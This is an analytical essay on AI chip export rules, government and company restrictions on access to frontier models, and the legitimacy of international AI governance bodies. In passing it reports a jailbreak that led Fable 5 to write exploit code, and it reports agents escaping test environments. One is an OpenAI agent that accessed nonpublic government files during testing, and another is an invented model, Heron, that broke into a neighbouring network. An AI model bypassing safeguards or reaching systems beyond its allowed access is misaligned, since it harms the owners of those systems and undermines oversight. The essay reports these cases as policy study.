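Chip companies and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The replacement came 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The caps and percentages therefore never applied to any shipment.

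The new rule has no national quotas. It deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s, to companies from China or another embargoed country. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

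Owners and operators of data centres can also need a licence for chips that are already installed. They need one if the data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case.

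Companies have to do most of the checking. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers must find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and a supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use if its customer refuses to provide that information. A cautious supplier may therefore turn down a sale that BIS would have allowed because the paperwork is incomplete, and people outside the two companies might never hear about it.

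BIS also required licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it thinks chips are unusually likely to be diverted. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports. As under the Diffusion Rule, an American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Decisions about chips have become important enough that BIS, the office that usually handles export controls, no longer makes them alone.

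### Export packages and deals in the Gulf

The Trump administration also promotes exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which invites company-led consortia to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Each consortium names the countries it wants to sell to and the federal help it seeks. The Commerce Department chooses which packages get priority for support such as loans and guarantees. The companies must still obey export controls.

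The companies therefore draw up the initial list of destinations. A government that wants an American package needs a consortium to see a market in its country, and a poor country with little electricity is unlikely to be any consortium's first choice. The Commerce Department could favour a package for such a country only if a consortium had proposed one.

In the Gulf, the US government has decided buyer by buyer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies have close ties to their governments. The Diffusion Rule would have applied a published limit to each country. These approvals were negotiated instead, so it is much harder for another country to work out what it would have to offer.

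The November 2026 rule continues this approach. Sales to the UAE need a licence unless they involve only certain preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A company on the approved list has an advantage over a local competitor that isn't on it.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led coalition of governments that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a country. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined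 in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

On 15 November 2026 ten coalition members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the coalition, expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week. Taiwan was not among the ten, despite TSMC's importance to the supply chain.

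According to the full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and data networks. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains, security and the use of AI in important industries, and five have been proposed so far.

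The declaration doesn't give signatories a right to chips. Singapore signed it, but at about the same time BIS released a rule that requires licences for Singapore. The UAE also signed and faces a licence requirement. Holland & Knight expect the BIS rule to disrupt chip designers in Israel, another signatory, if they don't already have American approval. Saudi Arabia isn't one of the ten signatories, yet the Saudi company Humain got its chips.

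Even so, membership has probably improved some countries' standing. Half the signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) were in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule, below countries such as Belgium and New Zealand. They now sit in the same working groups as Japan and Britain and can argue for easier licences there. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA, although the State Department had said Pax Silica wasn't meant to isolate anyone.

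Companies didn't sign the declaration. At the retreat where governments signed it, UAE officials discussed security with CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and infrastructure with The Boring Company, which digs tunnels, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The talks between governments were separate. Companies still decide where to build factories and data centres, how much to invest and which permitted customers to supply first, so if the working groups want a chip factory in India, they will have to persuade a company to build it.

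### OpenAI asks for a government reserve

Companies can also influence how much compute governments buy. In a May letter to congressional leaders of both parties, Lehane (2026) asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that would let the US government run frontier models whenever it needed them. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, but didn't say how much to spend or name a bill.

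A reasonable argument for this is that AI models improve within months, while a new data centre takes much longer to build, so a government that waits for a dangerous new model before ordering chips will be late. Lehane cites Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, because it sells models to the government and the government needs compute to run them securely. All the products Lehane mentions in the letter are OpenAI's. He doesn't ask Congress to reserve the compute for OpenAI, but public money for computers would remove one of the main obstacles to its sales to the government.

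The request would cost more than the comparison with oil suggests, because oil keeps for decades and AI chips become outdated within a few years. Lehane wants the supply to be "refreshable" and says the problem needs more than a single round of funding. The government would therefore have to keep buying new chips every few years. TSMC's most advanced production lines are already full, at least for now, so buying chips for a reserve would probably make other customers wait longer. Congress would be allocating compute to the government without having to decide which customers would get less.

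### Is this just a market?

In some ways, the market decides where advanced chips go. No government assigns chips to Microsoft, and Nvidia sets its own prices. A company that wants to build a data centre in Texas needs money and electricity but no export licence. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute got it mainly by paying for it.

The allocation of chips also depends on American licensing rules, so two customers who offer the same price for the same chips often have different chances of getting them. A company with its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to order 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, while a company with its headquarters in Texas can place the same order without one. A data centre in France could rent 1,000 H100s to a German carmaker without trouble, but its supplier would need an American licence if the tenant were a Chinese carmaker.

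Sellers also lose business they want. Congress is adding the MATCH Act, which would further restrict what ASML can sell and service in China, to the annual defence bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The Dutch and French governments oppose the Act. In December, ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other European companies announced plans for their own chip design centres, cloud services and AI infrastructure, to make Europe less dependent on the United States and China. ASML's most advanced machines still go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, so Europe would still have to buy its leading chips from abroad for some time.

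Companies' ordinary business decisions can have political effects. A cloud company may choose Brazil over Kenya because Brazil has more customers and better power lines. If several companies reason the same way, Kenya ends up with little compute, although no official decided that it should. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, wrote after the San Francisco Declaration that AI "cannot be left to tech companies and the markets alone", even though the UAE has benefited more from those companies than most countries have.

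A government's decision is also easier to challenge than a company's. Anyone can send BIS comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and a supplier that needs a licence can apply for one. Kenya has no equivalent way to object when a cloud company builds elsewhere.

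## How does treating AI as a security matter affect who is included?

Treating AI as a security matter makes it easier for governments and companies to exclude people quickly, privately and without appeal. In 2026 the US government cited security to cut off close allies as well as rivals, while AI companies chose who could use their strongest hacking models. Exclusion makes the world safer only if the people kept out can't get a similar model elsewhere. Security concerns can therefore justify holding back a dangerous model for some months, but they are a poor reason to keep China out of shared testing and incident reporting.

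### How an issue becomes a security matter

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) that an issue becomes a security matter when people successfully present it as one, a process they called securitisation. A speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting, such as a state or an economy. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures that break rules people would normally insist on. For example, a government might keep its reasons secret or act without consulting parliament.

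In Buzan and colleagues' terms, a speaker who presents an issue as an existential threat has made only a "securitising move" until the audience is persuaded. Altman and his co-founders made such a move in 2023, when they warned of existential risk and asked for an international inspectorate, which no government then created.

The theory doesn't settle whether a threat is real. Wæver generally thought it better to handle issues through ordinary politics, where opponents can bargain and object. He called returning an issue to this process desecuritisation. Ordinary politics can still produce strict rules. Legislatures regulate explosives strictly, for example, but they publish the laws, and courts hear complaints.

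Buzan and colleagues are vague about which audience must accept a security claim. It could be voters, a parliament or a few officials. This matters a lot for AI. The foreigners who lost access to two American models in June 2026 had no part in accepting the claim that justified it, and most Americans heard the claim only after the models had gone.

### Why AI models fit dual-use rules badly

Export controls on dual-use goods usually start from a list. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, gives each listed item a classification number and describes it by features that officials can measure. For example, a machine tool can make parts for cars or missiles, so the list can set a precision limit. Chips also suit this method because their performance can be measured.

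A general-purpose model is much harder to describe. The same ability helps a bank find a flaw in its own software and helps a thief find it, and the model also has uses unrelated to security, such as writing speeches. A limit based on training compute would cover all of these uses. A limit based on hacking ability would need a reliable test, and the result would change whenever the developer adjusted the model's safeguards.

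American law also controls "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points out that the June order against Anthropic never identified an item for which the models were needed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that some of a model's answers could count as technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. That would justify controlling those answers, but it would justify cutting off the whole model only if the developer couldn't filter them out.

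It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export, since the customer sends a prompt and gets an answer while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked it.

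The government could reply that customers can copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply unconvincing. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

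The weights themselves fit export law better, because someone can copy them and carry them across a border. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled them. As Rozenshtein notes, a control on weights would mainly affect a lab's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who make its models safer. It wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

### The access lists that companies wrote

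Anthropic began restricting access to its strongest model before the government did. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, according to Anthropic. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

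On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic consulted the US government, among others, but set the security requirements itself.

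OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber takes applications instead. A company describes the defensive work it wants to do, its representative proves their identity with a government document, and OpenAI decides whether to grant access. OpenAI can later suspend the customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund, and the terms provide no appeal. Companies often reserve such rights over ordinary software, but they matter more here because a hospital that loses access may face attackers who have a model as capable as the one it lost.

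Both programmes screen people by what they do, which is sensible if the aim is to help defenders first. But neither company has to explain a refusal to anyone outside the company.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees and to foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

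The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send privately to one company. BIS had often used such letters to stop particular sales of chip equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. One legal provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter also covered civilians in allied countries such as Canada.

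The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws were minor.

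Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other labs could check it fairly easily. If it is right, the order took almost no capability away from attackers.

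Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work, but the government hasn't published the assessment. He also said the letter didn't need approval from the other departments that review ordinary licence applications. BIS therefore needed less agreement to cut off a model worldwide than it normally seeks for a single shipment of chips.

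On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners of Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls. He lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to a letter that DW describes. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it stops harmless programming requests more often too.

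### Two requests from the White House

The next restriction came in late June, when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved access one customer at a time. TechSpot found the approval criteria unclear, but said the aim was to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments could use the model.

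OpenAI agreed but said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default", according to Fortune. The restrictions had ended by 8 July. A White House official then denied giving OpenAI permission, saying the company had never needed any, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

If that is right, a customer who had to wait had no official decision to challenge. OpenAI could have refused the request, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had lost two models because of an order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

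In September the National Cyber Director's office similarly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. AISI normally tests leading models before release. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September, from AISI.

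A US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which the institute's director told a parliamentary committee about the test. Either the policy was newer than the official claimed, or the government had applied it unevenly.

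Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that AISI could test the latest models again. He had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Few countries could gain access to the models through such high-level contacts.

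| Restriction | Who decided | Evidence | Way to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, after consulting the US government and others | Anthropic's tests and its partners' findings | None announced |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | The applicant's answers and identity check | None in the terms |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce secretary | Amazon's report and an unpublished government assessment | Negotiation, a licence application or a lawsuit |
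| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | General security concerns, with no published assessment | OpenAI could refuse; customers had no formal route |
| Early access for AISI | The companies, at the request of one White House office | None published | Diplomacy |

The only lawsuit in the table came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court to strike down the order.

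War on the Rocks argues that even if the government had good technical evidence against Fable 5, it should have evaluated it through a structured process. This seems right, and such a process needn't be slow. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. A government would have reason to want a say in the scale, since the companies that drafted it also sell the models.

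### The argument for exclusion

People who favour exclusion generally rely on three premises: some AI abilities enable grave harm, wider access spreads those abilities, and screening users slows the spread.

The claim about harm is strong, because if 50 organisations could find 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, criminals with the same model could find many too. Defenders also benefit from the model, but they have to check each flaw, write a repair and persuade everyone to install it, which Anthropic describes as the new bottleneck. If a model finds a flaw in an hour and the repair takes three weeks, an attacker who gets the model on the same day has almost three weeks to exploit the flaw. This supports giving defenders a head start but not excluding anyone permanently, because attackers can't use flaws that defenders have repaired.

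Giving people access to a closed model spreads its abilities less than publishing its weights, because the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Some users will still get past the safeguards or distil the model. A stronger objection to excluding people is that rival developers will reach the same abilities without access. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, exclusion would delay the spread of these abilities by a year at most.

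Whether screening helps depends on what it checks. Nationality is a bad criterion because it would admit an American criminal and exclude a Canadian hospital. Critics of the June order wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Checking a person's identity and work is much better but takes time. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need advanced cyber tools, and Glasswing had about 200. The company has since widened access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October, and vetted cyber defenders and life scientists can apply to use its newest restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

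The premises therefore justify a temporary restriction on particular abilities, with screening by occupation and a review date, but not an order against every foreigner.

### China

American policy on China combines exclusion and cooperation. The United States restricts China's access to chips, but in September Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). OpenAI suggested in May that China could join a global body, but in June it described a forum of democracies instead.

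In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail before travelling to Shenzhen for Trump's next meeting with Xi. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. The exchange he described has a lot in common with OpenAI's September plan for shared standards, but it is between two governments and doesn't depend on agreement among allies.

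There are good reasons not to give Chinese organisations the strongest American models. China is a military rival, and distillation could help its labs catch up. But these reasons don't apply to a warning that an AI agent has escaped its test environment and is attacking other computers. Such a warning is useful to the United States whether or not it trusts China with a model.

Much of the dispute over China's membership comes from treating access to models and the sharing of safety information as one decision. A forum that offers access to models as its main reward, as Altman's does, can't easily admit China, but a body that collects incident reports and compares testing methods could. The incident channel is a modest version of such a body, though it is useful only if each side promptly discloses embarrassing accidents.

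### American allies

Allies were among the first foreigners to get restricted models in 2026, but after losing access they were slower than American organisations to regain it. Glasswing's June expansion included organisations in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, according to Financial Times reporting in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. Ten days later the Commerce Department's order cut off all foreigners. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners. In September no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

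Britain was an especially odd country for the order to cut off, because AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, as Anthropic said in its June statement. A delay in testing also matters because if AISI finds a serious flaw before launch, the developer can fix it first. Once a model is public, attackers may find the same flaw while the developer is still working on it.

When Narayan announced that access had been restored, he said that a country relying on another's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

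This is a problem for any forum that, like the one Lehane described at the G7, offers allies steady access under American leadership. Such a forum could have softened the June order only if the United States had already promised to give members notice, show them the evidence or exempt their testing institutes. These are modest promises, and the exemption would also have let AISI keep its early access in September. Without such promises, allies have a strong incentive to pay for weaker models that the US government cannot switch off.

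### Countries with little compute

The countries that the Financial Times named in Glasswing's expansion are mostly rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list came from one unnamed person and may be incomplete. Still, Anthropic's way of choosing partners makes such a result likely. For example, an attack on an electricity company in Uruguay couldn't affect 100 million people, because the country has only about 3.5 million.

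Uruguay may still benefit if the company buys its control software from a large German supplier that belongs to Glasswing, because the company will then get the supplier's fixes. Focusing on widely used software is a reasonable way for a small programme to protect the most people. But nobody will look for flaws in software that the company wrote itself, or in an old system whose maker has closed.

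A country with little compute has little to bargain with. It has no frontier lab to inspect and few chips to declare, so a body that exists to manage dangerous models may see little reason to include it. But such a country still matters to security, because attackers can hijack badly defended computers there and use them against other countries. The botnet that Amodei fears could take over the internet would need many such computers. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for better defences in poor ones.

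Some of these countries could use an open-weight model instead. They could run it for a few security teams on a small cluster or rented chips, without the compute needed to train it. That would give them access that no foreign government could withdraw, as long as somebody keeps publishing good models.

### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer can test a model before release and train it to refuse dangerous requests. After release, it can't check who uses the model, suspend an account or add a better filter to copies already downloaded. A body that required its members to have these post-release controls would exclude open-weight developers, however careful they were.

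This may be the right result for the most dangerous abilities. A model that could reliably help an amateur make a biological weapon shouldn't be available for download, and membership rules should reflect that. For weaker models, the body could use rules that open developers can meet, such as independent tests before publication or a delay that lets defenders use the model first.

Excluding a developer from the body doesn't stop it from releasing models. Moonshot, for example, can publish a model without belonging to a Western forum. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. They may underestimate export controls on chips, which are physically scarce, but they are right that controls can't contain weights that are already public.

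American export law may even give developers a reason to publish their models' weights. It generally exempts software that is already widely available, so the government might find it harder to restrict an open-weight model than a closed one with strong safeguards. Fable 5 was easy to switch off because Anthropic had kept control of it.

### When security argues for wider membership

A country outside the body can still cause the harm the body exists to prevent, so the decision to admit a country depends partly on whether it could get a dangerous model without help.

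Suppose there is a chance *q* that a country builds or obtains such a model by itself. If it does, the chance of a catastrophe is 4% when the country is outside the body and 2% when it is a member, because members share tests and warnings. If members also receive each other's models, admitting the country adds 1 percentage point to the risk through leaks and misuse. The total risk is then 4*q*% if the body excludes the country, 2*q*% if it admits the country without giving it models, and (2*q* + 1)% if it admits the country and gives it models. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the decision depends on *q* and on whether members receive each other's models.

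| Country | *q* | Excluded | Member with models | Member without models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has frontier labs | 90% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Has little compute | 10% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

If members receive models, the body should admit a country only when *q* is above 50%. It would then admit the most dangerous country and exclude the harmless one, so some governments might start a frontier programme to win a seat. Membership without models avoids this because it lowers the risk from both countries.

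That result holds even if membership reduces the danger by much less than half. If membership cut the chance of catastrophe only from 4% to 3.5%, admitting the country with frontier labs would give a risk of about 3.2% without models, still below 3.6%. With models, the risk would be about 4.2%, and exclusion would be safer.

Including a country improves safety only if it takes part honestly. A government that joined, studied everyone else's tests and hid its own accidents would add nothing to safety, and some tests might teach it how to make a model more dangerous. The body could start by sharing information that is useful mainly for prevention, such as warnings about escaped agents and methods for detecting deception, and keep detailed tests for biological weapons among fewer members. It could then share more with countries whose reports turned out to be accurate.

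## What would make such a body legitimate?

A body is legitimate if it has a right to make rules that others have reason to follow. By one influential standard, neither Altman's forum nor the labs' planned standards authority qualifies yet, because democratic governments haven't agreed to either and outsiders would have few ways to challenge them. A United Nations body would include far more countries but might achieve little without the United States. The companies' best argument is that an imperfect body now is better than none. That is true only if it doesn't delay a stronger one.

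### Having a right to rule and seeming to have one

A body can be legitimate in two senses. It is legitimate in the moral sense if it has a right to make rules, and in the descriptive sense if people believe it has that right, whether or not they are correct.

The World Council for Safe Compute, the invented body in the first section, could easily win public trust with its Geneva offices and its former prime minister, even though its company members could block every new rule. A survey that found 80% of people trusted the council wouldn't show that it deserved their trust.

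Belief in a body's legitimacy matters in practice, because an international body without police depends on voluntary cooperation. But obedience is poor evidence of that belief, let alone of legitimacy itself. A Chilean company might follow the forum's rules to keep its access to American models and still think the forum had no right to set those rules.

### Participation, results and procedure

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways a government can earn democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when rules reflect what people want because they helped make them. Output legitimacy comes from rules that solve problems people share. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, which voters influence only weakly but which can do things no member country could do alone.

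The legitimacy of the labs' planned authority would depend almost entirely on its results. The public would have no part in choosing who runs it, so it would have to argue that its tests and auditors make AI safer. That is hard to show, because ten years without a catastrophe could mean that the standards worked or that the danger was smaller than people feared.

In a 2013 article, Vivien Schmidt added a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between participation and results. It depends on whether procedures work well and are visible to the public, whether decision-makers are accountable, and whether affected groups can get a hearing. She argued that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation can partly make up for poor results. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but corrupt or secretive procedure can discredit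 both.

For example, suppose the labs' authority tested Heron, the invented model that broke into a neighbouring network, and passed it at the second attempt without publishing anything. Lakeside's retraining may have fixed the problem, or the testers may have given in to pressure. Outsiders couldn't tell which, so even a correct decision would do little for the authority's reputation.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

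The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a more exact test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They had bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind. They wanted a standard less demanding than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions in order to cooperate. It has five parts:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The body must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the most basic human rights.
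- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and the cost of switching isn't excessive.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct must not depart grossly and persistently from its own procedures and stated goals.
- **Ongoing consent of democratic states.** Democracies must agree to the body and continue to agree.
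- **Openness to outside challenge.** Outsiders such as journalists, scientists and campaign groups must be able to get reliable information about the body, and to contest its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

Buchanan and Keohane ask for the consent of democracies in particular because a dictator's consent is little evidence of what his people want. They don't think democratic consent is enough, since democracies may neglect foreigners. Challenges from outsiders are meant to help reduce that neglect.

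None of the three bodies in the table exists, so the entries are assessments of their designs. The UN column refers to the institution that a group of governments asked UN members to explore in September 2026.

| Condition | Altman's forum | Labs' standards authority | UN institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | Probably met, unless it cut off models that basic services rely on | Probably met | Probably met |
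| Comparative benefit | Shared standards and perhaps steadier access, but no power of its own over a lab | Common tests and approved auditors, but no reported power to stop a release | Wide membership, but little hold on frontier labs without the US and China |
| Integrity | Unknown until it has to apply a rule to OpenAI | Unknown until one of its founders fails a test | Unknown until it has to confront a powerful member |
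| Ongoing consent of democratic states | Interest at the G7, no agreement | No government has agreed to it | Many democracies want to explore it; the US rejects global control |
| Openness to outside challenge | Independent experts would take part; no reported right of appeal | No reported duty to publish and no appeals | Depends on its charter; people whose government won't speak for them would probably struggle |

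The authority would need more consent as its influence grew. While it was a small club, the labs could fairly argue that it didn't need any government's consent, because it would make rules only for companies that join. That argument becomes weaker as other people start to rely on the authority's decisions. If governments bought models only from companies with an approved auditor, for example, a developer that never joined would have to follow the authority's rules or lose the sale.

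Altman's forum also falls short of what OpenAI has asked for. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki wrote in June that an international organisation should enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The forum Altman described on 1 July had no reported power to slow development, which lowers its comparative benefit.

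### The case for letting companies lead

The best argument for industry leadership has four premises:

1. AI companies know the most about frontier models, and good rules depend on that knowledge.
2. Governments are slow, and international organisations are slower.
3. The risks are near.
4. An imperfect body is better than none.

If all four are true, the companies should set up a body now and let governments improve it later.

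Companies know more than anyone else about their own models. But setting a safety standard also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which their knowledge doesn't settle. Testers can measure how often Heron breaks into other networks, but an engineer's opinion on how many break-ins the public should tolerate is worth no more than anyone else's. Altman seems to agree, since he told the G7 leaders that technologists have no "special wisdom about humanity", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (2026).

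A public body can also draw on experts from industry. In September, UN secretary-general António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier labs to engage with the UN's scientific panel on AI (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). Defenders of industry leadership could reply that these experts share only what their employers allow. The remedy for that problem is a legal right to inspect models, which only governments can create, rather than letting the employers write the rules.

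Critics are mostly right that the UN is slow. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, as saying in July that the international community was "not quick enough to protect our children". She concluded that willing governments and companies should act without waiting for all 193 member states. Individual governments can be very fast. The US government cut off Fable 5 three days after its release, but it relied on weak evidence and lacked a sound procedure. The companies haven't been especially quick. According to Brookings, Hassabis called for a US-led standards body at the G7 summit in June. By early December, the labs had launched nothing.

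The third premise has become much stronger this year. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent accessed nonpublic files on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal during testing. A government review found that the agent hadn't reached sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

However, near-term risks call for a body that can stop a lab, and the labs' authority has no reported power to do so. Some of the necessary work doesn't need a new body, because a lab can repair its own test environment. About 400 scientists signed an open letter in October that called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

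The remaining premise, that an imperfect body is better than none, rests on the wrong comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI already test models, and the EU's AI Act already binds developers. Under Buchanan and Keohane's condition of comparative benefit, a private body must add something to these and be better than whatever governments would build in its absence.

### When a weak body delays a strong one

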